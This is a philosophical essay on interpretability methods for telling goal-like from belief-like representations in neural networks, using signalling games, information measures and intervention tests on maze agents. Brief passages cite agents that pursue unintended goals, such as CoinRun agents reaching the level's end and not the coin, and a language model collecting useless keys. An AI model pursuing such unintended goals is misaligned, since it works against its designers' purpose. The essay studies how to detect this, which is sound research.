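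Ward offers two possible replies. The first is that the explanatory context determines which differences matter. Physiologists explaining a muscle contraction, for example, rarely care which junctions were involved. The drawback is that a state would then be a representation only relative to what someone was trying to explain. The second reply is that two behaviours are different only if the consumer treats them as different. Ward admits that this may be circular or just move the problem elsewhere. The problem is less serious in a grid world, where the designers have supplied a short list of actions, than in a robot whose motors can move in countless slightly different ways.

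Another objection comes from work on signalling games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Following David Lewis, several philosophers hold that a signal is a command if the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and a statement if the receiver deliberates or acts differently in different situations. On this view, a close connection to behaviour makes a state more directive, while Ward requires a loose one.

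Ward replies that these philosophers assume that the signal is a representation and ask which kind it is. If their criterion were used to test whether something is a representation at all, it would include the heart, which always has the same effect on the blood. The two views may agree if the close connection is with an outcome instead of a movement. A bee dance is loosely connected to particular wing movements but closely connected to arriving at the nectar. So if researchers try to measure direction of fit by correlating a state with "what the system does", the result will depend on whether they record the system's individual actions or where it ends up.

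Butlin had earlier considered and rejected the related requirement that the consumer of a representation must be able to respond to it in more than one way. He imagined a tree whose leaves close in response to a chemical, but which sometimes makes a second chemical that keeps them open. The tree's response to the first chemical now varies, but the first chemical is no more a representation than before. Ward's condition handles this case, because the variation only sometimes prevents the leaves from closing and does not help close them.

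A final objection is that Ward's condition implies that neuroscientists and psychologists are often wrong to talk about representations of commands and goals, because many of the states they describe this way can't produce flexible behaviour. Ward accepts this. She cites surveys showing that scientists are often unsure when to describe brain activity as representing something, and argues that they need a clear criterion even if it conflicts with how they now talk. The objection is weaker in interpretability, which has little settled practice to overturn.

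### Triggers and candidate goals in a network

Suppose that a researcher can set a candidate representation R in a maze network to different values. Write π_g(a | s) for the network's policy when the researcher sets R to g. The effect of setting R to g instead of h is then

Δ(a | s) = π_g(a | s) − π_h(a | s)

If Δ(left | s) is positive for every mouse position and maze layout, then setting R to g triggers left turns. But if g and h are destinations that R represents, the effect on left turns should depend on the mouse's position. A left turn should become more probable where it leads toward g but not h, and less probable where it leads toward h but not g. The mouse should also reach g from different starting points, and take another route if the researcher blocks the first one.

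Causal specificity is a further check. Setting R to the square next to g should bring the mouse to that square. A feature that only makes the mouse explore less might help it reach any destination, but it would fail this check, just as the cerebellum's balancing states do not represent throwing.

The result can be misleading if the mazes are too easy. In an empty room, a network that always moves left will bring the mouse to the left wall from every starting point. The outcome is constant, but the network has only one behaviour, which adding an obstacle will reveal. A network that has memorised the right move for each square of a few training mazes is a harder case. R might then lead to g by different routes in those mazes and fail in all others. Ward's condition sets no minimum range of circumstances, so a researcher should report the range tested, including whether it covers mazes the network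 has never encountered.

Whether R is a trigger also depends on the proposed content. If a feature in a walking robot always led to left turns, that would be no evidence that the feature represents a destination. But if it produced left turns through different leg movements on ice and on carpet, it could still be a directive representation with the content "turn left".

If R passes these checks, it is still only a candidate goal, because a belief can pass them too. If the network seeks cheese, setting its belief about the cheese's location to g will also bring the mouse to g, from different starting points and around obstacles. Ward's condition separates directive representations from triggers, but it was not meant to separate them from beliefs that guide action, which still requires the observation side of the test. The condition also doesn't require a network's goals to fit together. That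 requirement concerns whether the whole system is an agent, for which Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, emphasises unity of purpose.

### Where a network's functions come from

Ward's condition refers only to causes and effects, while Millikan's and Shea's refer to functions. Training is the obvious source of functions in a neural network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) ties the function of a configuration of weights to its role in reducing the training loss. If certain weights persisted because they made R guide the mouse to cheese, then guiding the mouse to cheese is R's function. This process is learning, which Shea's definition explicitly includes, rather than biological reproduction.

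However, training may have selected for something other than what researchers have in mind. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that after initial training, a language model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training, called fine-tuning, redirects them toward human beliefs. By similar reasoning, initial training might give a model's states only the function of helping to predict text. If so, a state could acquire the function of getting some task done only through later training that rewarded doing it.

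Training history also may not determine which of two functions an internal state has. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. The CoinRun agents are a clear example, because getting the coin and reaching the end fitted their training equally well. One could say that an agent's internal states acquired the function of getting the coin, so it failed at its own goal when researchers moved the coin, or that they acquired the function of reaching the end, so it succeeded.

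Ward's condition is more useful here. If a directive representation guided the agents, the outcome it reliably brought about was reaching the end of the level, even when the coin was elsewhere. Anyone predicting what such an agent will do in a new level needs to know this, whatever the training was meant to achieve.

Functions could also come from sources other than history. Chalmers notes that on many theories a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and that training conditions are only one option for those conditions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from June 2026, goes further and proposes replacing training history with the intentions of the people who design, deploy or use a system. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if its developers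 trained it to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function.

One difficulty is that engineers usually don't know what a network's components do, so they can hardly intend them to do it. The abstract gives ancient Roman concrete as a counterexample. This concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because the structures helped the concrete serve its purpose. The proposal also allows for error, since a component malfunctions if it is supposed to carry some information and fails to do so. Its main claimed advantage is that it fits the interests of interpretability researchers, who care more about how a model performs its present tasks than about what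 its training happened to stabilise.

Appealing to deployment functions works better for beliefs than for goals. A representation of the maze's walls has a deployment function because it helps get the mouse through the maze. But the goals that most worry safety researchers are ones that nobody intended and that may interfere with a system's purpose. Suppose the language model that picked up useless keys had an internal state that steered it toward keys. Picking them up contributed nothing to the assigned task, so steering the model toward keys would not have been the state's deployment function. An account of directive content that relied only on deployment functions would have to deny that the state represented a goal, however flexibly it led the model to keys.

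### States that training never selected for

Some history-based theories can assign content to new states. Millikan compares new thoughts to the colours of a chameleon. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the background. Likewise, she thinks a desire to climb Mount Everest backward can have a proper function even if nobody has had it before. On this view, a network that learned to navigate to many different squares could represent a square that was never a destination in training, because training selected the mechanism that gives the new state its function.

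Suppose training left a network, as a by-product, with a state that steers the mouse toward red squares, although doing so never reduced the loss and no mechanism has the function of producing such states. On Millikan's account, the state does not have the function of getting the mouse to red squares, but on Shea's it could acquire that function if further learning stabilised the behaviour. *Making AI Intelligible* mentions a similar worry about creatures that represent things absent from their evolutionary history, as people do when they care about iPads.

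The extreme case is a system with no history at all. If someone set a network's weights at random and happened to get exactly those of a trained maze network, both networks would compute the same activations and steer the mouse the same way. On a theory that relies entirely on selection history, only the trained one would represent anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, in general, a system without the right history can acquire content once it interacts with its environment, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. But a network with fixed weights does not learn from feedback, so the accidental copy could run through mazes indefinitely without acquiring content this way.

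The copy would acquire deployment functions as soon as someone used it to solve mazes. Ward's condition doesn't require even that, because it depends only on what the copy's states do and would do. No experiment on the two networks' activations could tell them apart, so an experimenter who relies on interventions is in practice using a causal criterion like Ward's. Experimenters can still use a network's history to choose which contents to test, and they may need it to determine whether a state is malfunctioning. But a state that can steer a system to the same place by several routes is a candidate goal even if it arose as a by-product of training.

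## Measuring direction by the information a state carries

A belief that guides action can pass Ward's checks as easily as a goal can, so researchers need another way to tell the two apart. One proposal is to compare how much information a state carries about the world with how much it carries about behaviour, which would require only recordings of the system as it runs. The proposal grew out of signalling games, which David Lewis developed in *Convention* (1969) to explain how conventions of meaning could arise.

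### Rain and umbrellas

The simplest game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Suppose one player, the sender, can see whether it is raining and turns on either a red or a green lamp. The other player, the receiver, can see the lamps but not the weather, and either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver takes the umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise.

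The players can learn a code without agreeing on one beforehand. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a simple way to do this. The sender has an urn for each kind of weather, containing a ball for each lamp, and the receiver has an urn for each lamp, containing a ball for each act. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current weather and lights the matching lamp. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that lamp and performs the matching act. Both put their balls back, and if the round succeeds, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Successful choices therefore become more probable, and the players can end up with what Lewis called a signalling system, in which, for example, the sender lights the red lamp when it rains and the receiver responds by taking an umbrella.

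In that system, the red lamp is on exactly when it is raining, and the receiver takes an umbrella exactly when the red lamp is on. "It is raining" and "bring an umbrella" are equally good translations of the red lamp, and nothing else in the game favours either. Lewis noticed this himself. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) says the meanings that evolve in such games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) concludes that the simplest games have too little structure to separate the two, so one has to add more.

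### Which player works out what to do

Lewis's test is whether the receiver deliberates, and a similar test applies to the sender. The sender of a descriptive signal only passes on what it sees, while the sender of a directive signal has already worked out what the receiver should do. A signal that fits both descriptions is neutral. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and produces an output as deliberating, even one in a single cell, so the test could apply to the layers of a network.

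This approach also makes sense of the alarm calls of California ground squirrels. The squirrels have two calls, which seem to stand for predators in the air and predators on the ground. Huttegger suggests that the "air" call is directive, for emergencies in which listeners must run at once, and that the "ground" call is descriptive, for slower approaches that leave them time to decide. This would explain why the squirrels sometimes give the "air" call when a ground predator is already close, and the "ground" call when a bird is still far away.

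In Huttegger's model, one state of the world requires the sender to deliberate and the receiver not to, and the other state requires the reverse. Simulated populations always evolved perfect communication with the right division of labour. In a second version, the players got half the payoff if the wrong one deliberated. Populations then reached the best arrangement about 80% of the time, and otherwise evolved so that one player did all the deliberating.

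Franke objected that linguists don't identify commands by finding out who deliberated. As Chen notes, this objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to animal signals, and it has little force for networks either. Kevin Zollman raised a more serious objection: even when the players divide the deliberation correctly, every signal still carries perfect information about both the state and the act. Zollman thought a description should carry perfect information about the state but not the act, and a directive should carry perfect information about the act but not the state.

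Zollman's own game (2011) gets this result by adding a second receiver. For example, there might be two guards, one of whom must patrol while the other stays at the gate, with the state of the world determining who does which. The sender could send both guards the same signal and let each work out their own part. This signal fixes the state, but averaged over the two guards it reveals nothing about the act, since one patrols and the other stays. Or the sender could send one guard a signal for patrolling and the other a signal for staying. Each signal then fixes the act, but someone who saw a "patrol" signal without knowing which guard received it would learn nothing about the state.

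The difference depends on averaging over the guards. For either guard alone, every signal goes with exactly one state and one act in both arrangements, as in the umbrella game.

### Comparing the two amounts of information

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, state the general rule as the Informational Asymmetry Principle. A mental state that is more informative about its source, typically the world, than about its destination, typically behaviour, is descriptive and not directive. A state that is more informative about its destination is directive and not descriptive. A state that is equally informative about both is descriptive and directive at once, which Millikan called a pushmi-pullyu representation. They measure informativeness by mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty, and treat the rule as fallible evidence rather than a definition.

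They credit the principle to Zollman and to Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, who modelled pain as a signal within an organism and concluded that its content is mostly directive. Pain has many causes but calls for a narrow range of responses. A weightlifter with a sore back may have injured it, be about to injure it or just be tired, but in each case the pain is a reason to stop lifting.

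The calculation is easiest to follow in small games. The uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit of entropy, and four give 2 bits. If H(X | M) is the average entropy that remains once the signal M is known, the mutual information is

I(M; X) = H(X) − H(X | M)

Dividing I(M; X) by H(X) gives the share of the uncertainty about X that the signal removes. This share is 0 if the signal is useless for predicting X and 1 if it determines X completely.

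Suppose first that there are four equally likely kinds of weather: drizzle, downpour, sunshine and cloud. The receiver still has only two acts, and the sender turns on the red lamp whenever an umbrella would be useful. The red lamp narrows the weather from four possibilities to two, which removes 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the weather. It also settles the act, which removes the only bit of uncertainty about the act.

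Now suppose the lamp shows only whether it is raining, but the receiver has four acts. In the rain, the receiver takes an umbrella if walking and a raincoat if cycling. On dry days, the receiver takes a sun hat if walking and sunglasses if cycling. The sender doesn't know how the receiver will travel, and walking and cycling are equally likely. The lamp removes all uncertainty about the state, but only 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the act.

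| Game | Share for states | Share for acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, two acts | 0.5 | 1 | Directive |
| Two states, four acts | 1 | 0.5 | Descriptive |
| Two states, two acts | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Without the division by entropy, all three games would be ties, because the lamp carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act in each. A signal can carry at most H(M) bits about anything, where H(M) is the signal's own entropy. When the state completely determines the signal, the signal carries all H(M) bits about the state, so it can never carry more bits about the act than about the state.

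In a typical network, the input fixes every activation. If "the state" means the whole input, a comparison in bits can therefore never classify an activation as directive. A researcher would have to compare shares instead of bits, or treat one feature of the input as the state.

### Signals with a separate marker

None of these games contains two signals with the same content and different directions of fit, like the belief and the intention about beer in the fridge. Zollman's players use only descriptions in one arrangement and only directives in the other. Chen wanted a game with both kinds, in which part of each signal marks which kind it is, as word order does in "The door is closed" and "Close the door".

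In Chen's game, the world has three parts, A, B and C, each with two possible values. The sender sees A and B, and the receiver sees C. The right act depends only on B if A has its first value, and on both B and C if A has its second. The sender's signal has two parts, and simulated players can learn to use the first for A and the second for B. Two signals can then agree about B but differ in their first part, so that the receiver can act immediately on one but has to check C before acting on the other. Chen therefore interprets the first part as a marker that distinguishes directives from descriptions.

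One could object that the first part just reports A, which would make the whole signal descriptive. Chen accepts this reading as legitimate and claims only that the other is also plausible. The information measure gives a third result. After the "directive" marker, the second part of the signal fixes both B and the act, which is a tie. After the "descriptive" marker, it fixes B but carries no information about the act.

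In other solutions, the signals also work perfectly, but their second part has no constant meaning. For example, the same second part may stand for one value of B with one marker and for the other value with the other marker. Only eight of the 24 solutions in which the players communicate and act optimally keep B separate from the marker. Simulated players who reached one of the 24 ended up with a separate marker about a third of the time. If networks learn in a similar way, a researcher who looks for a single direction marking goals might not find one, even in a network that keeps its goals and beliefs apart.

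### Earlier layers as sender, later layers as receiver

To use the measure on a network, a researcher can treat the layers before a candidate representation R as the sender, R as the signal and the layers after it as the receiver. For a maze network, the researcher would run the mouse through many mazes, each time recording the value of R, a feature of the maze such as the cheese's location, and what the mouse did. They would then calculate the two shares from how often each value of R occurs with each value of the maze feature and with each action.

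Activations can take so many values that the exact value of R might identify the whole maze, and with it everything the network will do there. Both shares would then be 1. Martínez and Barlassina say that the relevant uncertainty is that of the mechanism that uses the state, given the other information that mechanism has. The researcher should therefore count only the information that later layers can extract from R. A simple probe gives a rough estimate of this amount, but later layers may use more or less information than the probe does.

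The result again depends on whether the researcher records single moves or final squares. When the data combine many starting positions, a state that represents a destination may carry little information about the next move but a lot about the final square. A researcher who recorded only single moves might therefore wrongly conclude that the state was descriptive, because of the same averaging that affected the result in Zollman's game. The measure also doesn't separate triggers from directive representations, so a trigger for left turns would get a high score for acts.

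The estimates of future reward that many agents compute are hard to classify. Martínez and Barlassina discuss a similar case in people, the pleasantness of imagined outcomes. Someone who is thirsty but not hungry might imagine drinking water with a pleasantness of +10 and eating an apple with −1, and so choose the water. Martínez and Barlassina argue that in models of this kind of choice, pleasantness is highly informative about what the person will choose but not very informative about the world, since it also depends on hunger, thirst and attitudes to risk. By similar reasoning, an agent's reward estimates might count as directive.

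However, the estimates may determine the act only when taken together. The measure could then classify the whole set as directive without showing that any single estimate was an instruction.

Even with good data, a competent network can produce the same tie as the umbrella game. If a network always gets the mouse to the cheese, then the cheese's location, the network's record of that location, the mouse's target and the mouse's final square all match, so the record and the target each get 1 on both scores. To separate them, a researcher needs mazes in which the mouse goes somewhere other than the cheese. The measure has the same difficulty with the CoinRun training levels, where the coin is always at the end and so no state can reduce uncertainty about its location.

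Martínez and Barlassina offer a second rule of thumb, the Processing Stage Principle. A state closer to the intake of sensory information is descriptive, and one closer to the production of behaviour is directive. The rule is easy to apply to a network's layers because they are ordered from input to output, but it can mislead when the input includes the system's goal. If a prompt specifies which square to reach, a representation of the goal could appear in the earliest layers. The rule can also mislead about very abstract beliefs, which may be far from the senses, as Martínez and Barlassina acknowledge.

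It is unclear whether anyone has applied the information comparison to a trained network to determine a state's direction of fit. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) separately tracks what signals reveal about states of the world and about acts, but for senders and receivers in signalling games. Interpretability researchers already collect the necessary recordings, so the calculation would be fairly easy, though choosing which states of the world and acts to distinguish would be harder.

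### Regrouping the states

In the game with four kinds of weather, the lamp was directive because it left the receiver unsure whether the rain was a drizzle or a downpour. But if we describe the weather only as wet or dry, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the state, and the lamp removes all of it. The shares are then tied at 1 each, although the players behave exactly as before.

Finer categories can have the opposite effect. If we also divide the days in the game with two states and two acts by whether the date is odd or even, there are four states. The lamp still only distinguishes rainy days from dry ones, so the share for states falls to 0.5 and the lamp becomes directive.

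Martínez and Barlassina face a version of this problem in defending their claim that pleasantness is directive. They cite a 1976 study by Mower, in which people found warmth pleasant when their bodies were cold and unpleasant when their bodies were hot, and the reverse for cold. Pleasantness therefore carries almost no information about the external temperature or the body's temperature taken separately. Their opponents, who think that pleasantness describes things as good, can reply that it carries information about the combination of the two.

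Martínez and Barlassina answer that this combination is a disjunction: a cold body with warm surroundings, or a hot body with cold surroundings. They think cognition extracts unity from varied data instead of representing collections of unrelated properties. This is a good reason to reject categories like "rainy and an odd date", but it doesn't help us choose between "wet" and "drizzle", since both are natural. Even the combination of temperatures may be more unified than it looks, because in both cases the surroundings bring the body back towards its normal temperature.

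One could base the categories on the distinctions that a network's other states respond to. If no other part of a maze network responds differently to two locations, R's failure to distinguish them is little reason to call it uninformative. A researcher should choose the categories before calculating the shares, and report whether other reasonable categories would change the result.

### Correlation with an act

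A state can carry perfect information about an act without helping to cause it. Suppose a maze network has a feature that is active whenever there is a wall to the mouse's right, and in the mazes tested the mouse turns left in exactly those cases. The feature then predicts left turns perfectly. But the later layers may detect the wall in some other way, without using the feature. Removing it would then not change the mouse's turns.

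Similarly, a network with memory might keep a record of its last move. The record would match that move perfectly, but only because the move caused it. Tracking the order of events would show that the record came after the move, but it wouldn't show whether the later layers used the wall feature.

In *Signals that make a Difference*, Calcott and Griffiths raise this problem for the philosopher Brian Skyrms's measure of information in signalling games. They argue that the measure captures the information signals carry but not how information flows through a network of signals. To measure flow, one has to treat the signals as parts of a causal network. They also argue that signals can help explain their own origin and stability only if they are "difference-makers for acts". To find out whether R makes such a difference, a researcher has to change R and see whether the mouse acts differently.

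## Testing both sides by intervention

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour would not be enough on its own to work out what it believes and wants, because different combinations of goals and decision-making can produce the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as having two parts. The reward function r gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner p turns r into a policy, with whatever biases and mistakes the agent has. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to the cheese. Both of these descriptions fit everything it does:

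- The mouse wants to reach the cheese, and always picks the best move for that.
- The mouse wants to stay away from the cheese, and always picks the worst move for that.

The same reversal works for any agent. Write −r for the reward function with all its signs reversed, and −p for the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(r) = p(−r). If p(r) is the policy π, then

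(−p)(−r) = p(r) = π

The mouse might also want nothing and follow a fixed rule that happens to lead to cheese. Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Watching the mouse in more mazes would not help, because this is true even for an observer who knows the whole policy.

Preferring the simplest description doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both signs adds very little to the program, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the description in which the mouse wants cheese. The fixed-rule description is among the simplest. They argue, less formally, that the descriptions people find reasonable are more complicated, because these must include the strength of each of the agent's biases. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could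 invent a language that made the reasonable description shorter, but the result holds for any language that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. They conclude that inferring an agent's goals requires "normative assumptions" about its rewards or its planner, which observation cannot supply.

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour routinely assume that an agent moves towards what it values. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an agent's moves to estimate how much it valued each state of a grid world. They assumed that the probability of a move is proportional to exp(βg), where g is the value of the state the move leads to and β is a positive number. Reversing the signs of β and of every value would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The moves therefore can't show that the agent goes towards what it values, because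 they assumed this when they made β positive.

Beliefs allow a similar trade-off. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines explaining an animal's scream by saying that it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. He suggests two constraints that help to exclude such explanations. We can connect an animal's beliefs to things it can sense in its environment, and we can assume that its desires stay fairly constant unless something we know about, such as a large meal, has changed them. These constraints resemble the two sides of the direction-of-fit test, but Bennett assumes them for the whole animal, while the test checks them for one state at a time.

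Interventions can distinguish networks that have the same policy, because those networks may respond differently when a researcher edits their activations. But interpreting the results still requires assumptions. If setting R to a square X sends the mouse to X, someone could still say that R marks X as a place to avoid and that the rest of the network always does the worst thing. The working definition excludes this reading by stipulating that R is goal-like with respect to whatever the system steers towards when R represents it. This is a reasonable choice for anyone who wants to know where the mouse will end up.

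### From a probe to a lasting mismatch

A researcher can turn the working definition into a five-step experiment: find a candidate representation, change the world, overwrite the candidate, add an obstacle, and create a lasting mismatch.

Researchers usually find a candidate representation by training a probe and then checking that the network uses what the probe has found, as in the example of singular and plural verbs. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) formalises this procedure.

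Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Chalmers observes that training a probe requires knowing the truth about what it is meant to detect, and that the method doesn't obviously extend from belief-like states to goals. A picture of a maze shows where the cheese is, but not where the mouse is heading. A researcher could label each run with the square where the mouse stopped, using only mazes where it stopped somewhere other than the cheese. Those labels would be accurate only to the extent that the mouse reaches its goal.

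The researcher then changes the world, for example by moving the cheese without moving the walls or the mouse, and checks whether R changes to match. They should also change something irrelevant, in case R responds to any change. If R stays the same when the cheese moves, it is probably not a record of the cheese's location. If R changes to match the new location, it could be either such a record or the target of a network that pursues cheese.

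Next, the researcher overwrites R with a square X and watches where the mouse goes. The edit has to do more than change a probe's output. The 2026 paper *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* sets a useful standard for networks that simulate how an environment will develop. A single edit must start the intended course of events, and the result must differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target. The same comparisons make sense for the mouse.

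A failed edit is difficult to interpret. When Okcu and colleagues pushed a language model's activations towards a particular action, the model took that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push. They note that the model may still use the information, since other edits might have worked. Psychologists have the same problem with animals. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want sugar solution. If the rats behaved as before, the researcher might wrongly conclude that no desire was involved. Earlier experiments found that the switch affects rats only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson also warn against excusing every failure this way, because then nothing could count against the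 claim that an animal acts on beliefs and desires.

A successful edit doesn't show that R is a goal either. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, could redirect an agent by editing one activation, but editing a belief can also change what a system does. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), amplifying the representation of a belief that a model had not acted on tended to shift the model's final choice towards that belief.

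Adding an obstacle tests for the flexibility that Ward requires. The best obstacles make the network's usual behaviour counterproductive, because a well-trained habit looks purposeful in ordinary conditions. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal that came before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird gradually stopped, but then food followed the signal again, and this pairing brought back the pecking even though it lost the bird the food. A similar test for a maze network would block the usual path so that going in the usual direction took the mouse away from X.

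Researchers can also distinguish a goal from a habit by moving a reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers move the water in a rat's maze. If the rat stops running to the old location after very little further training, the researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal.

Finally, the researcher creates a mismatch that lasts long enough for either R or the world to change. If the proposed content is "the mouse is at X", the researcher can carry the mouse back to its starting point whenever it gets close to X, and check whether R changes, as a record of the mouse's location would, or stays the same, as a destination would. This test works only if the network receives information about where the mouse is, and if the edit would otherwise have lasted.

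### The same first move

The hardest case is telling a goal from a belief about where something is. Suppose a network steers a mouse that can see only the square it is standing on, and the cheese is on the left side of the maze. A researcher overwrites R once with X, an empty square on the right, and then leaves the network alone.

The mouse goes right whether R is the goal "be at X" or the belief "the cheese is at X" in a network that seeks cheese. It will take a detour around an obstacle in both cases, so the first four steps of the test may not separate them. If R is the belief, it should change when the mouse reaches X and finds no cheese, and the mouse should search elsewhere. If R is the goal, it should stay the same and the mouse should stop at X.

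What the mouse does after reaching X can also mislead. If the goal was only to visit X, R could lapse once the mouse arrived, and the mouse would leave just as it would if it had come for cheese and found none. If R is a belief that there is cheese at X, the network might be slow to give it up, and the mouse would keep waiting there even though there is no cheese. Two further experiments help tell these cases apart.

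| What the researcher does | If R is the belief "the cheese is at X" | If R is the goal "be at X" |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites R with X | Mouse heads for X | Mouse heads for X |
| Blocks the direct path | Mouse takes a detour | Mouse takes a detour |
| Lets the mouse reach X, which is empty | R changes and the mouse searches elsewhere | R endures and the mouse stays |
| Reveals on the way that X is empty | R changes and the mouse turns away | R endures and the mouse carries on |
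| Stops the network from seeking cheese | Mouse no longer heads for X | Mouse still heads for X |

Revealing that X is empty before the mouse gets there tests for a goal of visiting X, because the mouse has not yet satisfied that goal. If the mouse continues to X, the researcher still has to rule out that the network did not register this information or gave it little weight.

A researcher can tell a stubborn belief about the cheese from a goal by stopping the network from seeking cheese, because the belief should affect the mouse's route only while the network is seeking it. This test relies on how goals combine with knowledge, which Abel and Ho call perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, learning that stretching helps prevent injuries will lead someone to start stretching only if they care about avoiding injury. The difficulty is that the researcher must first find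 the state responsible for seeking cheese or, if the agent takes instructions, give it a different task.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the same logic to a model that predicts where simulated agents will go, using separate channels for their beliefs and desires. The researchers edited only the belief channel, marking an agent's likely destination as closed and other places of the same kind as open. This made the model less likely to predict that the agent would go to the closed destination. The researchers also put the simulated agent into the edited state and checked whether it went where the model now predicted. However, the model's designers had labelled its channels in advance, whereas a researcher studying an ordinary network is trying to discover those labels.

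Another possibility is that R is a temporary target computed from a separate belief about where the cheese is. Evidence that X is empty could then change R even though R is a destination. The researcher can test for this by watching R after the edit, before the mouse has learned anything about X. If the separate belief still places the cheese on the left, the network may soon reset R to the left, whereas an uncontradicted edited belief should last longer. The researcher can also check whether the edit changes other states that depend on where the cheese is, as Archer's point about inference suggests. Editing a belief should change them, but editing a target need not.

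### Two kinds of updating

So far, "R changes" has meant that activations change during a run. A network can also update by changing its weights during training, and the test can give different results for the same state depending on which kind of update we consider.

Suppose a network was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it now represents the cheese as being there whatever its input shows. At run time, this representation fails the observation side of the test. But if the researcher continues training with the cheese in many different places, and tracking it accurately improves performance, the weights may change until the representation follows the cheese, so a mismatch with the world can still lead to revision over training.

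Edits to a model's fixed weights raise the same issue. Chalmers describes work in which researchers altered a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave related answers, such as advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the change was fragile, and when given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not supply the tower's name. If a user then showed such a model an accurate guidebook, it might place the tower in Paris for the rest of the conversation but in Rome in the next one. The evidence would have changed the active representation without changing the standing one.

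Training is a poor test for goals because it can change them as readily as beliefs. If a network steers the mouse to the top right corner and researchers start rewarding it only for reaching the bottom left, further training will probably replace the old destination. Training works against the old goal because it conflicts with the reward, and would do so even if the mouse had reached the top right corner every time. This differs from dropping a false belief, which people do because the belief doesn't match the facts.

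A researcher should therefore say whether a result concerns updating at run time or during training. The run-time result is the relevant one for predicting what a deployed network with fixed weights will do. The training-time result matters more for judging whether further training would remove an unwanted state, but it doesn't by itself show that the state was a belief.

### Networks without memory

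A test of which side gives way also needs something in the network that can last. A network without memory computes its activations from the current input x alone, while a recurrent network also uses its own previous state h:

Without memory: hₜ = f(xₜ)

Recurrent: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the network without memory, a single edit to R disappears at the next step, when the network computes R again from the new input. The edit would disappear whether R was a belief or a goal, so its disappearance isn't evidence that R changed to fit the facts. If the researcher repeats the edit at every step, R can't change. The mouse may then go to X and stay there under either hypothesis, so the researcher loses the best evidence in the worked example.

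Other parts of the test still work without memory. The researcher can present inputs that differ only in where the cheese is and see whether R differs too, or hold R at X and see whether the mouse finds its way around obstacles. They can also hold R at X while changing what the network seeks. But they can't learn whether R, left alone, would have persisted after the mouse found X empty.

Even in a recurrent network, an edit may not last, because the network may recompute R from its input. A researcher should first make the edit and then give the network several steps of input irrelevant to X. R's disappearance after contrary evidence counts as a revision only if R normally persists through those steps.

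A language model can use its context window, the text it can take into account, as memory, but an agent built on one doesn't always keep its earlier text. Okcu and colleagues gave their agent the current grid at every move but no record of previous states or actions, so nothing carried over between moves. Within each move, the model wrote out its reasoning and could draw on it before choosing an action. When the researchers replaced part of this reasoning with text from a different decision, the model usually favoured the action from that decision.

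Editing text is a convenient way to make a lasting change, but it mixes the two sides of the test. The sentence "the cheese is at X" in an agent's notes may work as an altered memory, or as new evidence that the agent evaluates like any other statement it reads. Editing activations avoids this problem, but if the agent then writes "the cheese is at X" in its notes, later steps will read that sentence as input, and the researcher needs to track this too.

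### Whether there is anything objective to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither observing an agent's behavior nor probing its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, such measurements show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

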